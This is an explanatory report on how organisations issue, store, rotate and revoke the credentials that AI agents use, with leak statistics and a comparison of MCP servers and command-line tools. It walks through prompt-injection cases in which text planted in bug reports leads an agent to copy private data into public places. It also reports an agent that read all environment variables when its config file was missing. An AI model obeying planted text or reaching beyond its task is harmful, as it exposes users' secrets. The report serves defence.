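# Managing, auditing and revoking the credentials that AI agents use in organisations

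## What credentials an AI agent uses and who controls them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. Many of these actions happen on services that other companies run, such as code hosts, chat services and payment systems, which act only on requests that carry a credential. A credential, or secret, is any value that proves a right of access, such as a password, key or token. Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, without further proof of identity. An organisation that runs agents must therefore decide who issues each credential, where it is stored, what it permits, and who replaces or cancels it. It also needs an audit trail, which is a set of records that show who did what, with which credential and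 on whose authority.

Companies gave credentials to software long before AI agents existed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) groups agents with service accounts, bots and other programs that have their own identities. The number of agent tools has grown quickly. The same review cites a count of 177,436 that developers published in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

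An invented company has 40 engineers, whose agents use 12 outside services, including a code host, a chat service, a database and a payment system. Staff sign in to their work accounts through an identity provider, which also records their groups and rights. The agents came later, and each engineer connected their own. Alice, an engineer who will later leave the company, connected hers in an afternoon on her laptop.

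### One request from start to finish

Alice asks her agent to summarise the bug reports filed since yesterday and post the summary in her team's chat channel. The agent reaches both services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Agents can also run commands in a terminal or call a service directly, but MCP is now the common route. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP development kits a month. The agent application on Alice's laptop is what the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the host, and it connects to an MCP server for each service. An MCP server can be a small program on the same laptop.

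1. The host sends Alice's request to the language model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the host already needs a credential here, either a key or a login for the model provider.
2. The model returns a structured request to run a tool called `list_issues`, with the repository's name and yesterday's date as arguments. This request contains no credential.
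3. The host passes the request to the MCP server for the code host, which in Alice's case is GitHub.
4. The MCP server turns it into a web request to GitHub and adds Alice's token. GitHub checks that the token is valid and that its scope, the list of actions or data that it permits, covers reading these reports.
5. GitHub returns the reports, and the host adds their text to what the model reads next.
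6. The model writes a summary and requests a chat tool. Another MCP server adds another token, and the message appears under the account to which that token belongs, which may be Alice's own or a bot's.
7. The session, meaning one run of the agent from its start until it ends or someone stops it, comes to an end. All three credentials remain valid.

The model did not need to read any of the three, so a separate piece of software could hold the tokens and add them when a request is made, as some vaults and brokers do. On most laptops, however, the token is stored where the agent can access it.

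In the instructions for its MCP server, GitHub (2026) suggests storing the token in an environment variable or a `.env` file. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. A `.env` file is a plain text file in a project folder. Some agent applications cannot read such variables from their settings, so users have to paste the token itself into a configuration file.

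A command-line login is easier to overlook. Alice signs in to GitHub's command-line tool once, through her browser, and the tool keeps a token on her machine. Any agent that can run commands under her account can then run that tool as Alice, even if nobody meant to connect the agent to GitHub. Suominen (2026) points out in *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* that this login has no expiry date, and that revoking it cuts off every machine where the user signed in this way.

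The credential can also be stored off the laptop, on a remote MCP server or in a vault, which encrypts secrets and controls who or what may use them. The laptop then only needs a way to prove to the server or vault that the request comes from Alice.

### Tools on the laptop and tools on a shared server

In the local design, defined in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the host launches the MCP server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages directly on the same machine, without a login. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs local servers to take their credentials for the outside service from the environment. A local server typically serves one user. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the application that launched it, so unless Alice confines her chat server, it can open the `.env` file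 that holds her GitHub token. If all 40 engineers work this way, the company has a private collection of tokens on each of 40 laptops and no central place to find them.

A remote MCP server runs on a machine operated by the company or by someone else. It serves many users over the web, and the host has to identify itself to it. The specification recommends OAuth, the standard by which a user or organisation grants an application limited access to a service without sharing a password. The host then sends a token with every request. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must not forward the tokens it receives to another service. If it did, the other service's records could show requests as coming from the wrong source.

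A shared MCP server in front of a payment system therefore needs two separate credentials, the user's token for reaching the server and another for reaching the payment system. MCP covers only the user's token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, found that the connection from the MCP server to the service behind it often relied on custom code. A shared server lets the company cut off one engineer or all of them in one place, but an intruder who compromised it could take everyone's access.

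Using a remote MCP server does not guarantee any of this. Authorization is optional in MCP, and GitHub's hosted server accepts either an OAuth sign-in or a personal token that the user supplies. An engineer who chooses the personal token still has a long-lived secret on the laptop, even though the server is shared.

### Kinds of credential

An API key is a fixed string that lets software call a service, usually until someone cancels it. A personal access token is much the same but is tied to one person's account. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that these tokens "are like passwords". GitHub issues older "classic" tokens, which can reach every repository their owner can, and "fine-grained" tokens, which are limited to the repositories and permissions the owner selects.

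OAuth uses two kinds of token. An access token lets an application use the service, usually for a short time. A refresh token lasts longer, and the application uses it to obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again.

A service account is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. It still needs a credential, but one that does not depend on Alice's employment. Workload identity removes the stored secret. The platform on which a program runs checks which program it is and issues it a signed, short-lived proof. South describes SPIFFE, a standard for such proofs, and notes that it depends on control of the machines involved, so it works well inside one company but poorly with an outside service that cannot observe those machines.

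The GitHub lifetimes and cancellation rules below come from GitHub's reference list of its own credentials.

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Usually until someone cancels it | Often a whole account | Whoever administers the account, by hand |
| Classic personal access token (GitHub) | No fixed end; GitHub removes it after a year without use | Broad permissions on every repository the owner can reach | The owner; the organisation's administrators cannot see or delete individual tokens |
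| Fine-grained personal access token (GitHub) | Up to a year, or no expiry | Selected repositories and permissions | The owner or the organisation's administrators |
| OAuth access token | On GitHub, 8 hours for newer apps, long-lived for older ones | What the user approved | The user, by withdrawing the app's authorization; administrators can block the app |
| OAuth refresh token | 6 months on GitHub | New access tokens under the same approval | The user, in the same way |
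| Service account (nearest GitHub form: an installed app) | The account has no fixed end; each app token lasts 1 hour | What administrators granted | Administrators, by removing the app |
| Workload identity | Short, with automatic renewal | Identifies the program; each service sets its rights | Whoever runs the platform, by ending renewal |

A short lifetime and a narrow scope are separate protections, and scope is often the weaker one. Alice's agent only reads bug reports, but GitHub's MCP server lists the same required scope, `repo`, for listing issues as for writing files and merging code. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines `repo` as full access to public and private repositories, so a classic token with that scope gives an agent that summarises bugs permission to change the product. Alice can start the MCP server in read-only mode, which removes the writing tools, but the token's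 permissions don't change, and any other program that finds the token can use them.

A fine-grained token restricts what an agent can do, but it may still permit more than the task requires. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as permission to send email does not specify the task or the recipient. The set of scopes an agent holds also tends to grow. When an MCP server refuses a request for lack of permission, the specification calls for the client to request the missing scopes along with all those it requested before.

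### How an agent differs from a program with the same key

A short script could fetch new bug reports every night and post their titles to the chat channel with the same two tokens. The script's token may permit merging code, but the script never does so, and the extra permission does little harm unless someone steals the token or alters the script. An agent, however, might take any action that its token and available tools allow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, while an agent determines its workflow as it runs, partly in response to what it reads.

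An agent may read text written by strangers. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call it direct when the attacker adds the text to the user's own input, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page, a document or another outside source. Suppose the company has a public repository where anyone may file a bug report. A stranger describes a crash and adds a line telling whoever summarises the report to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. The agent has a tool for reading files, a tool for posting comments and a token that permits both. If the model complies, the agent can copy the file, and GitHub receives valid requests under Alice's name. Kim and colleagues cite a real case in which prompt injection gave access to private GitHub repositories.

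Ordinary programs have had injection flaws for decades, most famously in database queries. Programmers can fix those flaws by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as text in one stream. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists this mixing as one reason older access control methods fit agents badly.

Agents also start other processes, including scripts, command-line tools and further agents, and these may inherit the credentials. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can continue delegated work after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan, so closing the window on Alice's screen may not stop everything that is using her token. Agents' speed also makes them harder to supervise. South expects users to face thousands of permission requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Logs may not help much afterwards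 either, because services often record an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it.

To a service, an agent is still a client that sends requests, and South argues that the established methods for authenticating software remain the right starting point. These methods can limit which requests succeed, but they do not establish whether Alice wanted a particular request.

### The five stages of a credential's life

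Every credential in the company goes through issue, use, replacement, cancellation and review, unless a step is missed. Someone issues a credential by creating it and choosing its scope and expiry date. Alice did this alone for her GitHub token, on her settings page. Surapani and colleagues propose a more thorough process, in which the organisation records an owner, a purpose and a list of permitted tools before anyone creates a credential.

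An agent sends its credential with each request, and copies may accumulate in configuration files and in the environments of other programs. Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and retiring the old one. Someone has to find every copy first, because anything that still relies on an old copy will stop working once the credential is retired.

Revoking, or cancelling, a credential or a grant of access makes it stop working before it would expire. Alice's departure is the obvious reason to do this. Surapani and colleagues add several reasons that have no equivalent when a person leaves, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model and the discovery of a prompt injection.

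A credential review checks each credential that still works against the person and purpose it was meant for. The review must also cover the agent's tools, because an agent approved to read a calendar can do far more once its owner adds a payment tool, even though the calendar credential has not changed. If a company has 40 engineers who each hold one credential for each of 12 services, it has 480 credentials to check, not counting those for second laptops and shared keys. Administrators cannot see individual classic GitHub tokens, so they have to ask the engineers about them.

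## How agent credentials leak

A credential leaks when a copy of it reaches a person or program that was not meant to have it. The new holder of a bearer credential can use it immediately. Most counts of such leaks come from public code, which anyone can search, but private code probably contains more exposed credentials. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

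### Secrets in public commits

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's files, and it normally stays in the project's history even after someone deletes the file. The number of public commits grew faster than the number of secrets, by 43% to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

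This total covers all kinds of software and does not count agents' credentials separately. Keys for AI services came to 1,275,105, up 81% in a year, but ordinary programs that call a language model also need them.

Commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. This does not show that Claude Code caused the difference, because its users may start more new projects, connect them to more outside services or make larger commits, each of which would raise the rate whichever tool they used. Many may also be beginners, since 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Isolating the tool's effect would require comparing similar developers doing similar work with and without it. GitGuardian itself warns against reading the gap as a simple tool failure, because developers still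 decide what to accept and publish.

### Keys in configuration files

GitGuardian also looked at configuration files on public GitHub that connect agents to MCP servers. It found 24,008 unique secrets in them and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. More may have worked, because the firm has no automatic test for many kinds of secret, such as generic passwords and private keys. Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings. A connection string usually contains a database's address, a user name and a password, so whoever finds one may need nothing else to read the data.

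GitGuardian puts much of the blame on setup guides, which often tell users to paste a key into the configuration file. Astrix, which sells access control for agents, studied such guides in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Its research team searched GitHub for MCP servers, favouring popular projects, and downloaded the README (introductory guide) from 5,205 repositories. The team then used a language model to classify the credentials each guide mentioned. By this count, 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth.

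These percentages are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, which leaves some 3,600. The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers, and Skverer doubts its accuracy even on whether a server needs a credential. Roughly 86% of the servers whose credential type it did identify used static keys, so static keys would still be more common than OAuth even if the model had misclassified many servers. The survey dates from October 2025, and it measured which credentials guides request, not which have leaked.

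Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some MCP servers have to ask for an API key because the services behind them do not support OAuth.

Keys also end up in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. These files are meant for a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. Radware's *The New .env* describes a recurring example where a note on fixing an "API key invalid" error includes a working key. Anyone who can read the repository can then read the key, and the agent sends it to the model every session.

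### Keys that scripts print

A skill is a package that adds an ability to an agent. It contains instructions in ordinary language for the model, and often scripts that the agent can run. Developers share skills through public marketplaces. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP, then narrowed the sample in four steps.

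1. They searched each skill's text and code for words and patterns associated with credentials. They set aside the 8,343 skills that had none.
2. They checked whether the remaining skills appeared to send, store or print a credential, or contained suspicious instructions. This left 3,156.
3. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated environment that held fake, individually marked credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content that included a planted instruction. In 1,427 cases they saw signs of a leak.
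4. Three of the researchers compared what each of those skills did with what its documentation declared. They cleared 907 and confirmed 520.

The 520 affected skills made up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. Chen and colleagues judged 437 of the skills carelessly written and 83 malicious. One of the malicious skills offered weather forecasts and sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

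Most of the issues caused by carelessness came from printed output. Programmers often print values while testing a script, and some forget to remove the line before they publish. When a person runs the script, the value appears on their screen, but when an agent runs it, the agent application adds the output to the text that the model reads, as it does with any tool's result. A printed key therefore reaches the computers that run the model, and it can stay in the model's context for later steps. Text planted in a web page may then be enough to make the agent reveal the key.

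One skill for Google Workspace printed its access and refresh tokens, and Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak by planting an instruction in their test environment. A single leftover print statement like this defeats the purpose of keeping tokens away from the model. This kind of exposure accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness, or 73.5%.

Of the 437 carelessly written skills, 237 did not leak reliably in ordinary runs. The researchers counted them because a planted instruction made each one leak at least once in three attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. The study may also have missed leaks, because its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a key after a script copied it to another variable. Leak rates may differ in other marketplaces.

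Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their code or documentation. In about 72% of these cases, the project's commit messages showed signs of AI assistance. Chen and colleagues do not give the same figure for skills without leaks, so it is hard to tell whether AI assistance made the mistake more likely.

After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. Deleting a credential from the original repository does not delete it from the forks, which the original's owner usually has no right to edit. Revoking the credential makes every copy of it useless at once, but many owners never do so, and GitGuardian has found leaked secrets that still worked years later.

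### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command that the user has not yet permitted. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, according to the security firm Lakera.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to check something in the company's database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, and she approves it permanently to avoid another interruption. Her approval saves the command, including the password, in plain text in a file that she may never have opened. If she later publishes the folder containing that file, she publishes the password too.

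Apiiro, another security firm, searched public GitHub for such cases. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the settings file and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, about 1%. Secrets from earlier versions of projects, settings that teams share and saved conversations with agents brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, but the total of 2,539 requires IT Post's figure of 1,379 for the settings files.

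Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, overstates the role of command approvals by attributing all the secrets to them. A secret in a saved conversation may have got there without anyone approving a command. Apiiro did not test the credentials, so nobody knows how many worked.

KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten settings files above 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 among files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the problem with several recent models, which suggests that the cause is how Claude Code stores approvals rather than the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved complete commands this way by default. After Apiiro published its findings, the head of Claude Code said that Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets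 from the saved commands.

Lakera had looked for the same file in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials, or one in 13. That is a much higher rate than Apiiro's, but from a far smaller sample. Both firms examined only files that had already been published, so a company would have to search its engineers' laptops to find out how many have a password in a settings file.

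### Three incidents and their causes

**One token can give an agent too much access.** The stranger's bug report at the invented company closely resembles a real demonstration from May 2025. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers used GitHub's MCP server to connect an agent to a test account with one public repository and several private ones. They planted an instruction in a public bug report. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, it read the private repositories and put details from them, including the user's salary, into a public pull request (a proposed change that anyone can view).

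The token never leaked. The agent used it normally, and the attacker did not need a copy. The damage was possible because the same token gave access to a public repository, where strangers can write, and to places where the user kept private information. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented it. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

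Invariant, which offers security tools for agents, proposed a rule limiting agents to one repository per session. GitHub later began scanning for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. This can stop an agent from publishing a token, but it isn't designed to catch other private information, such as a salary.

Credentials can leak when any program on a machine can read them. In August 2025 attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The malware searched developers' machines for tokens and keys and posted them in public GitHub repositories that it created. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and treats each repository as one machine. About half of the secrets were still valid when GitGuardian analysed them, although GitHub had already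 removed most of the repositories.

The malware also tried to use the AI tools that some victims had installed, asking them to list files worth stealing. It tried this on 366 machines but got the list on only 95, partly because some of the tools refused. The refusals did little to protect the victims, since this was mainly a theft from developers' machines and the malware could collect tokens without a model's help. Using agents increases the loss from such a theft when it leads people to keep more keys on their machines.

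On August 28 the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, as Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* also describes. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which contained 82,901 further secrets. A developer who had installed one malicious package could therefore expose colleagues' credentials too.

After a later attack, known as Shai-Hulud 2, GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the 6,943 compromised machines. Most of the machines were shared build servers, so the figure does not describe a typical laptop.

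Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes an incident that came to light in November 2026. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer instead. This exposed secrets that included live passwords for production systems (those in actual use) and tokens for a human resources service.

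A conventional program that cannot find its configuration file usually stops with an error message. An agent may instead look for another way to finish the task. If Alice starts her agent from a terminal where she has set the payment system's key as an environment variable, the agent can read that key even during an unrelated job. She can avoid this by starting the agent with only the variables the job needs.

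The article's headline presents the account as the agent's own confession. A language model can be wrong about what it did, so a company in this position would need logs to find out which passwords the agent exposed and where they went.

### Four classes of failure

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, sorts failures like these into four classes:

- **Ambient bearer secrets** are credentials that the agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can all read, and that work from anywhere.
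- **In-agent controls** are safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to restrain, so that text which misleads the agent can also disable the safeguard.
- **Over-broad scope** means that a credential permits far more than the task requires, and for far longer.
- **Missing attribution** means that a service cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's, and that nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

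Ganesan, an independent researcher, uses the classes to argue for a new way of authenticating agents, which nobody has yet built in full. The classes come from five incidents, chosen because each illustrated a different mechanism. The GitHub demonstration and the Nx attack are among the five, so the classes fit them as expected. The missing configuration file, the printed keys and the saved approvals are a better test because they were not among the five.

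| Case | Ambient bearer secrets | In-agent controls | Over-broad scope | Missing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP demonstration | No | Partly | Main cause | Not a cause |
| Nx attack | Main cause | Partly | Made the second phase possible | Not a cause |
| Missing configuration file | Main cause | Unclear | Unclear | Not a cause |
| Keys printed by skills | Main cause | No | No | Not a cause |
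| Passwords in saved approvals | Main cause | Yes, in an unexpected way | No | Not a cause |

Ambient secrets account for most of the cases, but Ganesan's definition covers only who can read a credential where it is stored. The printed keys and saved approvals leaked because software copied them elsewhere, often without the user's knowledge. A company could protect every `.env` file on its laptops and still publish a database password in a settings file. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach would deal with both problems.

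The evidence on in-agent controls is more mixed. Ganesan's other incidents include attacks in which settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that ask whether to trust it. In the GitHub demonstration, the confirmation prompt worked, but users could switch it off for convenience. The saved approvals do not fit the definition well, because nobody tricked the agent into ignoring the control. The leak came from the control's own record of what the user had approved.

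The GitHub demonstration showed that a token's scope matters even when no credential leaks. Narrow scope does not prevent theft, but it limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. In the Nx case, the attackers could make private repositories public only because some of the tokens they stole carried that permission.

Missing attribution makes an incident harder to investigate. If a pull request containing private data appeared under Alice's name, the company would first have to find out whether she or her agent had opened it. Missing attribution did not cause any of the cases in the table, and Ganesan does not list it as the root cause of any of the five incidents.

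## Why developers working alone give these controls less weight

In early 2026 developers argued publicly about whether agents need MCP. The best-known criticism was Eric Holmes's February post, *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI*. A command-line interface (CLI), such as GitHub's `gh`, lets a person or an agent run a program by typing a command. Holmes argued that agents already use such tools well and that a developer's existing logins are enough. Tiwari (2026), in *Is MCP Dead?*, counts five complaints in the post: MCP takes up the model's context, is hard to debug, combines poorly with other tools, makes signing in harder and adds software that someone has to keep running.

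### The case for existing tools and logins

Language models see many examples of common commands in training, so an agent needs little explanation to use them. The developer Simon Willison writes in *Too many MCPs* that giving a coding agent `gh` uses close to zero text tokens (the fragments of text that models read and providers bill for, unrelated to access tokens). With MCP, many agent applications send the model a description of every tool with every request. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a GitHub server with 80 tools adds about 55,000 text tokens before the agent does any work.

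Commands also combine well. An agent can list 500 bug reports with one command and pass them straight to another that keeps only yesterday's, so the model reads only a few lines. Ronacher (2025) had already complained in *Tools* that with MCP most of this combining goes through the model. If a command fails, the developer can run it themselves and see what the agent saw.

For credentials, the most important point is that agents can use a developer's existing logins. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, describes agents on a personal machine whose owner has signed in to the tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The agents run those tools on the owner's behalf, so nobody has to issue them credentials of their own. MCP servers can also cause problems on a personal machine. Hall, in *MCP Isn't Dead. We're Just Early*, defends the protocol but reports finding more than 100 leftover server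 processes that had severely slowed a Mac.

### The reply on behalf of organisations

In *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (March 2026), Charles Chen concedes much of this. Chen advises developers always to prefer a command-line tool that the model knows from training, and sees little use for an MCP server that runs on the developer's own machine. The savings from using a command-line tool shrink when a company writes its own, because the model has never seen it and must read its help pages first.

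These controls depend on remote MCP servers that a whole organisation shares. The server holds the keys to outside services, and each engineer signs in to it through OAuth. The company can record which tools its engineers' agents use and which of them fail. When an engineer leaves, the company only has to revoke one OAuth token, because the engineer never had the other keys. Charles Chen says that centralising tools this way "really has no relevance for individual vibe-coders", meaning people who have agents write their software with little checking.

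The two posts therefore disagree less about solo developers than their titles suggest. Tiwari, who writes for a vendor of MCP tools, says the CLI is the better choice when the agent can run commands, a good command-line tool exists and the user is a developer on their own machine. A developer working alone usually meets all three conditions, but so does Alice in a company of 40 engineers. Her existing logins work just as smoothly there, yet the company has to find and cancel them when she leaves.

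### What MCP costs in practice

Practitioners had estimated that MCP uses between 3 and 35 times as many tokens as equivalent commands. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found that none of these estimates included enough detail to be reproduced, so they ran their own test with seven agent applications and five models. Agents had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers then checked the repository instead of trusting the agents' reports.

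In 13 pairs of runs, the same application and model completed the task with both MCP and the CLI. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many text tokens as the CLI, with a median ratio of 0.93. Alier Forment and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because most of it rests on single runs. The choice of agent application made a larger and more consistent difference. The median completed run used between 14,660 and 288,808 text tokens, depending on the application.

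This test supports part of Holmes's case. The two applications that do not support MCP completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment using ordinary commands. Among the other five, 3 runs in 19 failed both with and without MCP, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of the money spent with MCP and 2.2% without it.

The number of tokens that tool descriptions use also depends on how an application delivers them. One application fetched descriptions only when the model requested them. Its median MCP run used about a third as many text tokens as the median runs of the four applications that sent the full list every time. Other differences between the applications could explain some of that gap.

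In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave agents the same functions in two forms, as MCP tools and as commands. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 36.6 points lower with MCP than with commands on simulated household tasks, but 4.9 points higher on simulated web shopping. A solo developer who finds commands cheaper may be right about their own set-up, but that may not hold for another model or task.

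### Central control does not require MCP

The dispute conflates the choice of how an agent calls a service with the choice of where the organisation keeps the credential for it. A local MCP server can leave a long-lived key just as exposed as a command-line tool would, and a command-line tool can work with central control. *Cognee's CLI Replaces MCP OAuth in 100 Lines* (Myriel, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that signs in before the first command runs and obtains a limited, revocable credential linked to a particular user. The product is the vendor's own, but the design uses nothing specific to MCP.

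Signing in through MCP has also become easier in some cases. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets users of its MCP server sign in with their existing identities and permissions.

Some defenders of MCP make a narrower argument, about keeping credentials away from the agent, that applies to one person as much as to 40. Willison (2025) quotes the engineer Kenton Varda, who wants the agent application to handle the API token and never reveal it to the agent. Willison (2026) also quotes a comment by Sean Lynch that MCP's real value is keeping the sign-in process out of the model's context. A solo developer has no departing staff, but their agent can still print a key or follow a planted instruction. On this point, Charles Chen concedes too much when he calls central servers irrelevant to individuals.

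### Counting the copies

Suppose the example company's 40 engineers share one key for each of 12 services and store every key on each engineer's laptop. The company then has 480 copies of 12 keys. If each engineer had a personal key for each service, the company would have 480 different keys. With a credential broker, which adds the real credential to a request so that the agent never holds it, the company would keep 12 secrets in one place and give each engineer one sign-in.

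| Arrangement | What 40 engineers hold | When Alice leaves | What one developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys | 480 copies of 12 keys | 12 replacements, each sent to 39 people | 12 keys |
| Individual keys | 480 different keys | 12 cancellations | 12 keys |
| Broker | 40 sign-ins, plus 12 secrets in the broker | 1 cancellation | 1 sign-in, plus 12 secrets in the broker |

Shared keys are by far the worst arrangement when someone leaves. Replacing 12 keys for each of 39 people means 468 updates, which would take 39 hours of staff time at five minutes each. A company may put the job off, and Alice's copies would keep working until it was done. With individual keys, someone has to cancel only Alice's 12, if they can find them all. The broker requires a single cancellation, as long as Alice never had the stored secrets.

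When *n* people use *s* services, they have *n* × *s* items to look after without a broker and *n* + *s* with one, so the broker saves (*n* − 1)(*s* − 1) − 1 items. For one developer, the saving is always −1. With 12 services, for example, the broker raises the total from 12 items to 13, so it can seem only to add work. For two people using 12 services, it reduces the total from 24 to 14. For two people using two services, the total is four either way.

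The same formula applies to machines. A solo developer who keeps all 12 keys on both a laptop and a rented server has 24 copies. A broker with a separate sign-in for each machine would again reduce the total to 14 items, made up of the 12 keys and two sign-ins.

The number of items is only a rough guide to effort or risk. Someone has to run the broker or pay for it, and if it fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A sign-in that opens 12 services also needs more protection than any one of the 12 keys. But a broker keeps the 12 secrets off the laptop, even for a solo developer. If a thief copies the laptop's files, the developer can cancel one sign-in instead of replacing 12 keys, although the thief may have access to all 12 services until then.

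### Which reasons rest on evidence

Working alone removes some of the reasons for central control. A one-person business has no departing staff whose access it must revoke, no colleagues whose actions it must tell apart, and usually no auditor who asks for records.

Researchers have asked developers about the effort of setting up controls. For *Pushed by Accident*, Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leak. Almost all of them complained about the time and money it takes to adopt a tool for managing secrets, including the work of adapting existing projects and teaching colleagues to use it.

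The survey answers fit that complaint. When asked which protective measures they knew or had used, 55% of respondents mentioned keeping secrets out of the code, for example in environment variables, and 29.4% mentioned blocking files with secrets from the repository. Only 5.5% mentioned rotation or short-lived secrets. The question was open-ended, so some respondents may have left out measures they used. The percentages combine freelancers with other developers, so they do not show whether people working alone do less.

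Small firms report a similar obstacle. *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, examines why such firms do not adopt a single login for all their services. According to SC Magazine's *CISA publishes recommendations for SMBs to adopt single sign-on*, the agency held focus groups with small businesses, vendors, service providers and network auditors. Even experienced users had sent vendors many support requests, and CISA concluded that the time this takes makes proper set-up too expensive for firms with few resources. The focus groups cannot establish how common this obstacle is.

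Set-up takes work immediately, while a serious theft may never happen, so developers are tempted to wait. Some of Krause's interviewees had done so. The paper gives two different figures for how many of the 14 had used no preventive measures before their leak, 8 in one place and 3 in another. One interviewee from a startup said that it adopted all of its measures after the leak.

Other people may also bear part of the loss. Suppose Alice leaves the company to work for herself, still using 12 services, and a broker would cost her $2,000 a year in time and fees. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone steals her keys, and the broker would halve the damage, so it is worth 1% of the possible loss each year. If a theft would cost Alice $20,000, the broker is worth $200 a year to her, and she sensibly declines it. If the same theft would also cost her clients $400,000, the broker is worth $4,200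 a year to Alice and her clients combined, which is more than it costs, so her decision is bad for them as a group.

These figures are invented, but losses of this kind do spread beyond the developer. Three of Krause's interviewees reported financial damage to their company or team, and in three cases people outside it were affected because customer and client secrets had to be replaced. The study did not test the economic argument that developers choose weaker controls because others bear part of the loss.

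*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about a third of whom answered as freelancers or independent developers. Across the whole sample, 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The paper tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no significant link in any of them.

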